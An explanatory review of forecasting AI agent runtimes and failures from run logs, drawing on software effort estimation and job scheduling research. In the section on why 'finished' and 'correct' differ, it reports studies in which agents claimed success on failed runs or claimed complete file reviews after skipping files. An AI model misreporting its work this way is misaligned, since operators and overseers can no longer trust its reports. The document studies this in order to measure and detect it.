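# Forecasting how long AI agents take and how often they fail from logs of past runs

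## What is forecast, and what a log of agent runs records

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, inside software that lets it run commands, edit files, search the web or call other programs. A run may take anywhere from a minute to many hours. Many runs fail, and some failures look like successes until somebody checks. Run forecasting is the attempt to predict how long a new run will take and whether it will fail, using records of past runs.

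The forecast is usually for an operator who has, say, twenty tasks in a queue, results due in five hours, and a log of the same agent's runs from last month. The operator wants to know when a run will finish, whether it will fail, and, if it has produced no output for a while, whether it has stalled. A run has stalled if it has neither ended nor made progress for longer than is usual for runs of its kind. The answers come from different parts of the log, and a method that answers one question well can be useless for another.

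### Tasks, runs and agents

A task is a piece of work given to an agent, together with a test of whether the agent did it. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Within a run, the agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes for Anthropic's own product. The model receives the prompt and requests tool calls, the software executes them and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

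The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, memory and limits. "Agent" here means the model and harness together, as it does in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which timed agents on 222 tasks. These terms vary between papers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" for the tools and prompts around the model and "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts and grades it.

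Runs can also be grouped into model-task pairs, each containing all the runs of one task by one agent configuration. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on these pairs because runs within a pair share the same agent and task, so any differences between them come from the run itself.

### Four measures of length

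Runtime, steps, tokens and human time measure different things. Runtime is the clock time from start to end, and the operator's deadline applies to it. Steps are passes through the agent's loop. Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads and writes, and the bill depends on them. Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task, which evaluators use to measure the task's difficulty.

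Developers count an agent's steps differently, and steps vary widely in length. Anthropic's worked example, a small bug fix, has four turns, but Anthropic's cap on turns counts only the three that involve a tool. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, counts every model generation as a turn, according to *Setting Limits*, part of its manual. It counts messages separately because one turn often produces several. A step can be a two-second file read or an hour of automated tests. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared the number of visible events in a run with its runtime. The correlation was 0.91 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and 0.52 in OpenAI's Codex. The squared correlations imply that event count accounts for about 83% of the variation in runtime in Claude Code and 27% in Codex.

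Token use grows faster than the number of steps, because each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. *TokenCast* (2026) presents a method for forecasting token use that starts from this fact. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the model processes 210,000 tokens in total over 20 steps and 820,000 over 40, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the total. Harnesses reduce this growth by summarizing old history when the conversation gets too long, which changes the growth rate abruptly at a point that is hard to predict.

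Runtime also includes time when the agent does nothing. Inspect therefore records both clock time and "working time", which excludes waits for a free model connection, pauses before a retry, and waits for a person's approval. Clock time can far exceed working time. *Debugging Stuck Evaluations*, a guide from the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives the example of a request on its 45th retry with 1,800 seconds between attempts, which comes to more than 22 hours of clock time and hardly any tokens. UK AISI warns that working time can undercount because it ignores background processes that continue during a wait.

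Human time depends on the task and not on which agent does it, whereas runtime varies between agents. On the same 222 tasks with no time limit, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found median runtimes of 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Runtime is also affected by serving speed, which is how fast the provider's machines produce tokens.

### How runs end

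| Ending | What the log shows | What a forecaster gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Loop ended normally, test passed | A full runtime and a success |
| Declared failure | Loop ended normally, final message admits the gap | A full runtime and a failure |
| False report of success | Loop ended normally, final message claims completion, test failed | A full runtime and a failure that only the test reveals |
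| Crash | An error, sometimes with no final record | Time until the crash, whose cause may lie outside the agent |
| Limit on time, steps, tokens or cost | The name of the limit | A minimum for the runtime |
| Operator stop | A cancelled status | A minimum for the runtime, outcome unknown |

The harness does not distinguish between the first three rows. Anthropic's software attaches a code to each finished run, with separate codes for the turn limit, the budget limit and an error during execution. The code for a normal ending is "success", which means that the model stopped calling tools, and the loop does not test the work.

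Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, and UK AISI notes that the score is nearly always "incorrect". The logged failures therefore include both tasks the agent could not do and tasks it did not have time to finish, so doubling the time limit may lower the failure rate even if the agent has not changed. Runs that were cut short are called censored runs, and they need their own statistical methods.

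### Why "finished" and "correct" are separate fields

Agents can report success on runs that failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks such as payments and shopping. Agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they stop, and a program separately checks what they changed. Of 1,879 failed runs with a stated status, 1,425 (75.8%) had "success" in that field. Another 3,120 runs had no status. Advani excluded two agent designs because they wrote "success" on completing every run, whatever had happened, which made the field useless as a label.

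Those were old models, of the GPT-4o generation, but newer ones have the same problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve recent models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents probably skip more in long file reviews than in most work, so the rate may not apply to other tasks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a lower rate in ordinary use, where 37.24% of 435 reports from real coding sessions contained at least one false or unsupported claim. That isn't a failure rate either, since a report can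 misdescribe work that succeeded.

When agents misreport their results, they seem to overstate their success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents had to build other agents, nine reports conflicted with the record, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that when labelling a log, it is sensible to accept reports of partial completion or failure and check claims of success.

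The scoring can be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug that made one benchmark underestimate a model's ability by 16%, and they want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision alongside the agent's work. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect records every correction to a score with its author and reason, so a forecaster can see whether failure labels have changed.

### Which fields a usable log needs

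*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agent logs from ordinary software logs because agent logs must capture exchanges with the model, tool use, and messages between agents. For forecasting, the field list in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* is a good template. It includes start and end times, clock time and working time, turns, tokens, errors, retries, scores, and any limit that halted the run. It also includes the limits in force, with any changes the operator made midway, and the model, task version, software package versions and code revision. These last four fields are easy to neglect, but without them nobody can tell later which runs belong to the same model-task pair.

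Spotting a stall takes finer detail than a run's start and end times. UK AISI's *Tracing* documents Inspect's trace log, which has one entry for the start of each action and another for its end. A start entry with no matching end entry identifies an action that is currently hanging. METR also looks at the sequence of recent model calls. If failures alternate with successes, the run is getting past a temporary problem, while an unbroken row of failures means it is stuck.

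Anthropic warns that the cost fields may read zero after a crash, in which case a simple average counts the crashed runs as free. The basic usage field covers only the main loop and omits subagents, to which an agent delegates parts of its work. Inspect writes a log even when an evaluation is interrupted. Long runs have more time to be interrupted, so discarding these logs makes agents look faster and more successful than they are.

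Logs from different harnesses don't share a format by default. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes raw agent logs as flat, unstandardized text and points to OpenTelemetry, an open project for monitoring software, which now defines shared conventions for tracing agents.

### Forms of forecast and how to score them

The simplest forecast is a single number, such as "20 minutes". The simplest score for such forecasts is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of their misses. *TokenCast* uses it for token forecasts. If a run forecast to take 10 minutes takes 20, and one forecast to take 60 takes 50, both forecasts miss by 10 minutes, so the mean absolute error is 10 minutes.

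But being 10 minutes out is surely worse on a 20-minute run than on a 50-minute one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko score by ratio instead. For each run they divide the larger of forecast and runtime by the smaller, then take the geometric mean over all runs to get a typical factor of deviation. In the example the ratios are 2 and 1.2, so the typical factor is the square root of 2.4, about 1.55. A perfect forecaster scores 1. The factor treats a forecast of half the runtime and one of double the runtime as equally bad, so it doesn't show whether a forecaster tends to forecast too high or too low.

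An interval, such as "between 10 and 40 minutes, with 80% confidence", shows how uncertain the forecast is. Intervals are scored by coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If a forecaster issues ten 80% intervals and six of the runs end within theirs, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow. The score must also account for width, because a forecaster could get full coverage with intervals from one second to one year.

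A forecast of failure should be a probability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Forecasts of 0.9 for a run that fails and 0.2 for a run that succeeds give a score of (0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.025. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 0.5 every time gives 0.25. The score rewards calibration, which means that about 20% of the runs given a 20% risk of failure fail.

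AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking, not calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. If two failed runs have scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and two successful runs have 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairings are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. When Advani asked language models to tell false successes from real ones in customer-service transcripts, no setup scored above 0.65. Dividing every probability by ten would leave AUROC unchanged but make the Brier score much worse. AUROC is therefore enough for an operator who only wants to know which runs to look at first, but deciding whether a 30% risk justifies a backup run requires calibrated probabilities.

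### The history median

An operator can make all of these forecasts directly from the log, without a model. The operator picks a reference class, the set of past runs similar enough to represent the new one, and bases the forecast on what happened in those runs. The history median is the middle runtime of that set.

Suppose nine earlier runs of a task took 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 20 and 95 minutes. The median is 11. No other fixed forecast has a smaller mean absolute error or a smaller typical factor of error on those nine runs, which is one reason the median is a hard baseline to beat. If conditions have not changed, the next run has an 80% chance of falling between the shortest and longest of the nine, so 6 to 95 minutes is a fair 80% interval, though a wide one. A run still going after 30 minutes has lasted longer than eight of the nine earlier runs. That is reason to suspect a problem,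 though the 95-minute run did end on its own. Forecasters can quantify that suspicion with the hazard, which is the chance that a run ends in the next moment given that it has lasted this long.

The expected total time for a queue of tasks depends on the mean run time, not the median. If the twenty waiting tasks all resemble this one and run one after another, the mean of those nine runs, about 20 minutes, puts the total at nearly 6 hours 45 minutes, past the five-hour deadline. Using the median would give only 3 hours 40 minutes. A single 95-minute run accounts for most of the difference, and with only nine runs it's hard to say how often another like it will occur.

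For failure, the counterpart of the history median is the failure rate of the reference class, and the accuracy of this forecast depends mostly on the choice of class. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two bug-fixing tasks from the same software project, each attempted ten times by the same agent, which solved one task nine times and the other once. If both tasks are put in one class, the failure rate is 50% and the Brier score is 0.25, the same as for a forecaster with no information. If each task is its own class, the failure rates are 10% and 90%, the Brier score falls to 0.09, and the AUROC over all twenty runs reaches 0.90. (Within either task the AUROC stays at 0.50, since every attempt gets the same forecast.) The 0.09 is optimistic because the rates come from the same twenty runs used to score them, and a fair test would use runs the forecaster had not yet seen.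 Narrow classes are also harder to use in practice, because most tasks in a real queue don't have ten earlier attempts, and each update to the model or the harness makes the old runs less predictive.

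## Expert judgment compared with formulas in earlier fields

When a new task has no close match in the log, the operator can fit a formula to whatever runs exist or ask someone who knows the work. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since the 1950s, and software engineers have done so since about 1990. Formulas were usually more accurate in psychology, but not reliably so in software. Agent runs have something in common with both fields, so the reasons for the difference matter.

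### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book on how to turn facts about a person into a prediction, such as whether a patient will recover. One way is for a clinician to think the case over, perhaps discussing it with colleagues. The other is to put the facts through an equation or some other fixed procedure. Grove and Meehl (1996) call this the mechanical method in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

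Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and clinicians usually did worse than formulas. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) recounts that by 1986 Meehl counted nearly 90 studies, on topics from football results to liver disease, and hardly six favored the clinician even slightly. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the studies on human health and behavior. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl's later preface, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, gives the total as 136 studies, with no more than 5% in the clinician's favor. The two methods nearly tied in the remaining studies, half of the total or a little more, which is still a good result for the formulas because they cost almost nothing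 to reuse.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl gave two reasons in 1989 for the advantage of formulas over experts. First, a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas an expert who sees the same case twice may give two different answers, at least one of which must be wrong. Second, a formula fitted to data weights each fact by how well it has predicted past outcomes. Experts find this hard, partly because they get poor feedback on their earlier judgments and so can't easily tell which facts are predictive.

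They also said that a comparison is fair only if the expert and the formula have the same information. In a clinic, researchers can arrange that by giving both the same test scores. In a software company, the expert has usually read the client's requirements, attended the meetings and worked with the programmers, and very little of that knowledge can be put into an equation.

### Software projects

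Software managers estimate effort, the hours or months of work a project will take. The best-known formula is Cocomo, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 and revised in 2000. *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation* (Menzies, Yang and colleagues, 2016) gives the revised formula as 2.94 × S^b × M, where the result is effort in person-months and S is the program's length in thousands of lines. The exponent b depends on five ratings, such as how well the team works together, and M is the product of 17 multipliers for factors such as the programmers' ability and the required reliability. For a project with average ratings, b is about 1.10 and M is 1. A program of 100,000 lines would take about 465 person-months and one of 200,000 lines about 997, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the estimated effort.

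Magne Jørgensen, a researcher at the Simula laboratory in Norway, reviewed 16 studies that compared experts' estimates of software effort with estimates from formulas. He classed an estimate as expert judgment if a person arrived at the final number by intuition, and as a formula estimate if a calculation produced it. The table shows the number of studies on each side. Every row except the last compares the average expert with the average formula.

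| Comparison | Experts ahead | Formulas ahead | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 studies | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Field studies only | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Formula with no local data | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Formula with local productivity figures | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Formula built from local or similar projects | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Same information for both | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra information for experts | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Best formula against average expert | 1 | 7 | 0 |

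The ten-to-six count overstates the experts' lead. Twelve of the studies reported the average error as a percentage of the actual effort. Weighted by the number of estimates in each study, the average error was 99% for the experts and 107% for the formulas. Without one laboratory experiment, it was 78% for both. None of the field studies found a large difference.

The three rows on local data show how far each formula had been calibrated, or fitted, to the organization that used it. (This is different from the calibration of probabilities.) Off-the-shelf formulas mostly did worse than expert judgment, while formulas built from the organization's own projects did better more often than they did worse. Jørgensen describes the connection between calibration and performance as weak. That seems right, since there are so few studies and some appear in more than one row because they tested several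 formulas.

Extra information seems to have mattered more. The experts' average error was 157% when they had only the formula's inputs, compared with 36% in eight studies that gave them more information. The projects may have differed in difficulty, and a few very inaccurate estimates inflate the 157% figure. In an experiment by Vicinanza, Mukhopadhyay and Prietula (1991), five professionals estimated ten finished projects from a list of 37 attributes, with no description of what the software had to do. Their average errors ranged from 32% to 1,107%. The most accurate expert compared each project with similar ones from memory. The least accurate had a background in military software and had never worked on projects like these. Cocomo's error was 758%, which was lower than that expert's but higher than those of the other four.

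The manager's choice of expert therefore matters a good deal, but past accuracy is only a moderate guide. Among twenty experienced programmers with similar backgrounds, the correlation between accuracy on earlier and later tasks was 0.40. Comparing two programmers' earlier errors correctly predicted which one would be more overoptimistic 68% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss.

Four of the 16 studies tried combining judgment with formulas. In one, 14 project leaders estimated a single project that had taken eight person-months. Their own estimates averaged 28.4, two commercial tools gave averages of 27.7 and 48.5, and the leaders' final estimates, made after seeing everything, averaged 27.7. Combining estimates can't help much when they are all wrong in the same direction. In another study, a plain average of expert judgment and two kinds of formula was more accurate than the best single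 method, because when one was far off, at least one of the others usually wasn't. A third study found an improvement when experts blended the estimates themselves, and in the fourth the experts alone were slightly more accurate than the combination. Overall, the combinations were about as accurate as the best single method, which is useful to a manager who doesn't know beforehand which method will be best.

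### Boehm's case for formulas

In 2009, Jørgensen and Boehm took opposite sides in a debate about expert judgment and formulas, *Software Development Effort Estimation*, although both favored combining the methods in practice. Jørgensen wanted researchers and companies to concentrate on improving judgment. Boehm replied that the ten studies out of 16 that favored judgment were not conclusive, and that the studies may not represent real practice. Many used finished projects, whereas managers need estimates at the start, when they may be off by a factor of two to four because too little is known about the requirements. Boehm added that if most companies rely on experts, the results aren't encouraging, since only four of the 50 completed projects in one analysis came within 10% of their estimates.

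Boehm also thought that researchers had often tested Cocomo unfairly. Organizations count lines of code and hours of work in different ways, and Boehm's team found threefold differences between the data in one evaluation and data that followed Cocomo's definitions. Other evaluations used only the basic version of the formula, which uses a project's size and general type. On Boehm's 63 original projects, the basic version came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort 29% of the time. A version that added 15 ratings did so 78% of the time. But Boehm had built the formula from those same 63 projects, and adding 15 ratings almost always improves a formula's fit to the data it was built from.

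Menzies and colleagues, including Boehm, later ran a fairer test. They took four sets of projects, 265 in all, and predicted each project's effort with methods that had learned only from the others in its set. These methods included averages of the most similar past projects, decision trees and two newer techniques. None ranked above the 2000 version of Cocomo with its original settings. One of the four sets had contributed to those settings, which gave Cocomo an advantage there. On a set of 17 NASA projects running up to 2010, which had not contributed, Cocomo had a median error of 34, compared with 49 for using the most similar past project and 90 for a recent regression method. On this scale, 100 is the error from picking a past project's effort at random. With only 17 projects, the gap between Cocomo and the most similar past project was not statistically reliable.

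Refitting Cocomo to local data brought little or no gain in these tests, which seems to conflict with Jørgensen's finding on calibration. Perhaps the 22 ratings already capture local differences that a simpler formula can reflect only when fitted to local data. For refitting, four to eight projects were enough to get results close to the full version's. Menzies and colleagues concluded that the choice of data to collect matters more than the choice of method. Their results support an old formula against newer ones, but they did not test any experts, so the results do not settle the dispute with Jørgensen.

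Boehm also argued that a formula doesn't lower its estimate because a customer or manager wants a smaller number. Somebody has to change the stated size or one of the ratings, and the change is on record. Jørgensen answered that people choose those inputs by judgment and can adjust them too, and had often seen companies use a formula to disguise an estimate they had already made. Eight of the 16 studies left little room for such adjustment, though, and the experts still did better in five of them.

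### Overruns and the planning fallacy

Software teams usually underestimate the effort their projects need. Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, put the average overrun at 30% to 40%, with 60% to 80% of projects over budget or late. They distrust the often-repeated figure of 89% from the Standish Group, a consultancy, because the company refused to explain how it chose its projects and its questionnaire seems to have had no separate category for projects that finished under budget. The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain, since none of the surveys used a random sample. Teams are also too sure of their estimates. Intervals that should have contained the actual effort 90% of the time contained it only 60% to 70%.

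Kahneman and Tversky named one cause in 1979. The planning fallacy is people's tendency to predict their own work too optimistically, even when they know their earlier predictions were too optimistic. Jørgensen's 2004 paper, *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, covers the experiments that followed. Buehler and colleagues found in 1994 that people estimating their own task think through the steps of doing it, while people estimating somebody else's task think about how long similar ones have taken. The outsiders' estimates were more realistic because they made more use of history. In a later experiment, the only effective remedy was to have somebody else make the prediction. Jørgensen found no study that had tested this on software teams. Separate experiments have examined whether agents are similarly optimistic about their own runs.

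Bidding also causes overruns, even when estimates are unbiased on average. Suppose three equally good teams honestly estimate 80, 100 and 120 days for a job that would take each of them 100. A client who hires the team with the lowest estimate gets a 25% overrun. InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, a later summary by Jørgensen, attributes many overruns to this kind of selection. In-house projects, where price matters less, don't show the same tendency to underestimate.

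### Reference class forecasting in practice

If people misjudge a job by thinking through its steps, the obvious remedy is to start from the record of similar jobs. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the outside view, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed it into a planning procedure called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg intended it to correct deliberately low estimates as well as honestly optimistic ones.

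The planner collects comparable finished projects, works out how far each one missed its estimate, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Suppose nine past projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.4 times as long as their teams expected, and the team on a new project expects 100 days. The median ratio, 1.3, gives an estimate of 130 days. For an 80% chance of finishing in time, the planner would need to allow 170 days, if the new project resembles the old ones. In the InfoQ summary, Jørgensen recommends a similar way of setting intervals from past errors, instead of asking experts for a minimum and a maximum. The history median is even simpler because it doesn't need anybody's estimate.

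Software researchers have tested a closely related method, estimation by analogy, which bases the forecast on the most similar past projects. The results in Jørgensen's 2004 review are mixed. For 140 changes to one industrial system, an analogy formula was more accurate than the experts. But the formula could use every other change, including later ones, while the experts knew only the earlier ones. In a study of 21 finished projects, one analogy formula was more accurate than the experts and two were less accurate. In a study of 19 projects, the best method had students choose the similar projects and a formula adjust for size.

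The usual objection to reference classes is that someone has to choose the class, and these results support it. In one experiment that Jørgensen describes, some professionals looked only at the most similar earlier projects and defined similarity too narrowly, which biased their estimates. Even a class that seems perfect may not make forecasts more accurate. When fourteen student teams built the same software from the same specification, forecasts based on earlier projects with that specification were no more accurate than the others, presumably because the teams worked at different speeds.

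### Computing jobs on shared machines

The closest parallel to agent runs comes from supercomputers, where hundreds of people submit programs, called jobs, to one machine. The scheduler mostly starts jobs in order of arrival. When the next job needs more processors than are free, a smaller job can run first if it will finish soon enough not to delay the larger one. Because this depends on how long jobs will run, users must submit an estimate with every job, and the scheduler kills any job that exceeds its estimate.

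Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, replayed logs from 1996 to 2003 covering about 409,000 jobs on four machines. Their simulated scheduler replaced the user's runtime estimate with the average runtime of the same user's last two completed jobs. It used the user's estimate if there was no such history or if the average was higher than the estimate. If a job outlasted its prediction, the scheduler raised the prediction and let the job continue.

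They measured accuracy as the smaller of prediction and runtime divided by the larger, so 100% is perfect. Suppose a user's last two jobs took 40 and 60 minutes, and the user allows four hours for the next one, which takes 45 minutes. The average of the last two jobs, 50 minutes, is 90% accurate, while the user's estimate is 19% accurate. Across the four logs, mean accuracy was 31% to 47% with the users' estimates and 60% to 62% with the averages. A job's accuracy is averaged over its lifetime, including the time after its prediction is raised, so corrections increase the new method's figures somewhat. The average job needed about 0.6 corrections. Waiting times fell by 18% on average, and by 23% when the scheduler also let the shortest waiting jobs fill the gaps first.

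So a two-line formula clearly beat the people who had written and submitted the jobs. But the users weren't really trying to forecast. They lose the job if their estimate is too short and at most wait longer if it is too long, so they overestimate. They also prefer round numbers, and 90% of jobs shared the same 20 values. Cui, Takizawa and colleagues, in *Clustering Based Job Runtime Prediction for Backfilling Using Classification*, describe the same overestimation on more recent systems. But Tsafrir and colleagues cite a study in which users were quite confident of their estimates and probably couldn't have done much better, so the incentive may not explain the whole gap.

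The scheduler had the opposite problem, since some of its predictions were bound to be too short. Even a cautious rule from earlier work, which added one and a half standard deviations to the average, predicted too little time for about 20% of jobs. To solve this, the scheduler used its predictions only for planning and still killed a job only when it reached the user's estimate.

Tsafrir and colleagues also tried 8,640 variants of the method and concluded that recent jobs are a better guide than similar ones. This was a surprise, because earlier researchers had gone to great trouble to find similar jobs. One or two past jobs worked best, and longer histories made scheduling steadily worse. The evidence for recency over similarity is not decisive, though. When the scheduler used the last two jobs only if they had the same user estimate as the new one, accuracy dropped from 60–62% to 56–59%.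 But under that rule it could make predictions for only 39–70% of jobs, compared with 84–90% without it, and had to use the poor user estimates for the rest. Some of the loss must come from those missing predictions. People on these machines also tended to submit the same kind of work repeatedly, so a recent job was often a similar one too.

### Broken legs and unstable conditions

Averages of past jobs can't account for a fact that has never appeared in the data. Meehl's example was somebody who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will give a high probability to another visit, but anybody who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Forecasters now use the term "broken-leg" knowledge for any decisive fact about a case that the formula lacks.

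In his debate with Boehm, Jørgensen gave the example of a serious conflict between a project leader and the team's best programmer, which he said no formula would include. Boehm pointed out that Cocomo's ratings cover how well a team cooperates. But somebody has to know about the conflict to give the low rating, so the formula depends on that person's judgment.

People can easily overrate this sort of knowledge. Dawes warned that knowing a field well is less closely connected to forecasting well than it seems. Irrelevant details can also mislead experts badly. In one experiment on software estimates, an early guess based on very little information biased the later estimate, even though the estimators were told not to use it. A formula avoids this kind of error when the irrelevant detail isn't one of its inputs.

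Sanders and Ritzman reported in 1991 that judgment did better than statistical forecasts when business conditions were changing, and worse when they were stable. This is plausible, because a person may have noticed a change that isn't reflected in a formula fitted to last year's data. Most studies, however, favor formulas when uncertainty is high, according to Jørgensen's 2004 review. Jørgensen suggests that the findings differ because there are two kinds of uncertainty. If outcomes have always varied widely, the variation is in the data and a formula can account for it. If something new has happened, such as a project much larger than any before it, the data contain nothing like it and the formula will probably do worse.

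### Which of these conditions hold for agent logs

In several ways, agent logs suit formulas better than software projects did. Menzies and colleagues had between 17 and 93 projects in each data set, and an operator can collect that many runs in days. The runs come from the operator's own agents, so a formula fitted to them is calibrated to local conditions, unlike the off-the-shelf formulas. Forecasters also see outcomes quickly if a test checks the work, which should help them improve both their own judgment and their formulas. The lesson about data collection also applies here, so a complete log is probably more useful than a method more elaborate than a median.

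Forecasts of agent runs are also easier to score. A software team may work harder to meet its estimate, or slow down to fill the time, so a result close to the estimate doesn't prove that the estimate was good. An agent that never sees the operator's forecast can't adjust to it. There is also usually no bidding to select the most optimistic forecast.

People and formulas usually don't have the same information, and they didn't in software. An operator who has read the task knows things that a table of past runtimes leaves out. Any comparison of the two on agent runs therefore has to include what information each had. The difference between the experts' errors of 36% and 157% suggests how much that could matter.

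Agent logs meet the stability condition least well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents differed up to twofold in median runtime on the same tasks, so switching agents could immediately make forecasts from an old log badly wrong. As with the 14 student teams, a history of the same task is of limited use if somebody else did the work. A person who has already tried the new agent might forecast better than the formula until the log has enough new runs or the operator applies one of the methods for changed conditions.

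The average run time of the last two jobs should be a workable forecast for an operator who sends an agent batches of similar tasks. It would be a poor forecast for a queue that mixes two-minute fixes with four-hour migrations, unless the operator grouped the tasks first. In either case, limits and forecasts need to be kept separate. For a task that usually takes ten minutes, a two-hour limit is sensible protection against a runaway process but doesn't predict the run time, and a ten-minute limit would be far too short.

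There will also be broken-leg cases, in which the operator has important information that the formula doesn't use. For example, the operator may know that the model's provider has an outage or that a password the agent needs has been revoked. It makes sense to overrule the formula in such cases and to record the original forecast, the new one and the reason. Boehm observed that the organizations best at meeting their commitments kept their estimates and compared them with what happened. An operator who does the same can check, after a few dozen overrides, whether the overrides made the forecasts better or worse.

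## Experiments in which agents and people estimate agent runs

An operator can get an estimate from a formula, from a person who knows the work, or from the agent itself. In 2026 several groups tested how well agents estimate, but almost no one has tested people.

### Forecasts in minutes

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents to read each of 222 tasks and estimate how many minutes it would take. The same agent did the task in a separate session with no time limit, so it couldn't adjust its work to match its forecast. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to training a small language model.

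| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical factor of error | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Average ratio of forecast to runtime | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Slope of forecast against runtime | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The agents mostly overestimated how long they would take, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy in people. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median runtimes were between 6 and 13 minutes. Even the smallest typical error was a factor of 2.6, which means a run forecast at 15 minutes would typically take about 6 minutes or about 39.

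The slope shows whether forecasts grow in step with runtimes. With a slope of 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long. With a slope of 0.89 the forecast is about eight times as long, and with 1.12 about thirteen times. Sol's slope is close to 1, so its main error is overestimating by a steady factor, which an operator can correct by dividing each forecast by that factor. If Sol's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which would fit the 83% figure, dividing every forecast by three would cut the typical error from 3.8 to about 2.6. The same correction would hardly help the other two agents, whose errors are mostly scatter.

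The slopes probably overstate the agents' forecasting skill, though. The tasks vary so much that a forecaster would get a fairly good slope just by knowing that an exam question takes less time than rebuilding a program. In a preliminary study that used only program-rebuilding tasks, two earlier agents had slopes of 0.24 and 0.19. Both guessed about an hour and a half for nearly every task. Opus 4.8's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 and it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, and only 1% of its forecasts were within that range. The two studies also used different models, so the kind of task may not explain the whole change in slope.

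Each agent did each task once without a time limit, so the typical error reflects both bad forecasting and normal variation between repeated runs. Even a forecaster who knew a task's true median would mispredict many individual runs. The experiment also could not include a history median, because one run per task provides no history. In addition, an agent cannot know when it makes the forecast how fast the provider will serve the model.

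Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, ran a similar test on 68 much shorter tasks, most of which the models answered in a single reply within 90 seconds. The median forecast was 6.1 times the actual runtime for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The paper's summary reports a four-to-sevenfold overestimate, which roughly matches the averages for these two models (7.0 and 4.4) but not the results for two small open models. Their median forecasts were 0.55 and 0.78 times the runtime, and their forecasts didn't reliably correlate with runtime.

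GPT-5's error also depended on its reasoning effort. The median forecast was 7.8 times too long at minimal effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort. Garikaparthi attributes the difference to the longer runs that more reasoning produces, which bring the actual runtime closer to a forecast that was too high. All the agents in the 222-task experiment ran at maximum effort, which may be one reason their bias was smaller. An operator who corrects forecasts by a fixed factor would need a new factor after changing the effort setting.

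Garikaparthi also tested ranking, since a scheduler may only need to know which of two tasks will take longer. The models were nearly always right on random pairs, but so would anyone be who simply assumed that coding takes longer than summarizing. Garikaparthi then picked 26 harder pairs, and accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 11 of these pairs, the task labeled harder was meant to be the faster one, and GPT-5 chose correctly twice. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, but one such result among four models is weak evidence that GPT-5 does worse than chance. Several of the pairs also differed by only a fraction of a second. The result on random pairs is probably more relevant to an operator's queue, where tasks can differ as much as a two-minute fix and a four-hour migration.

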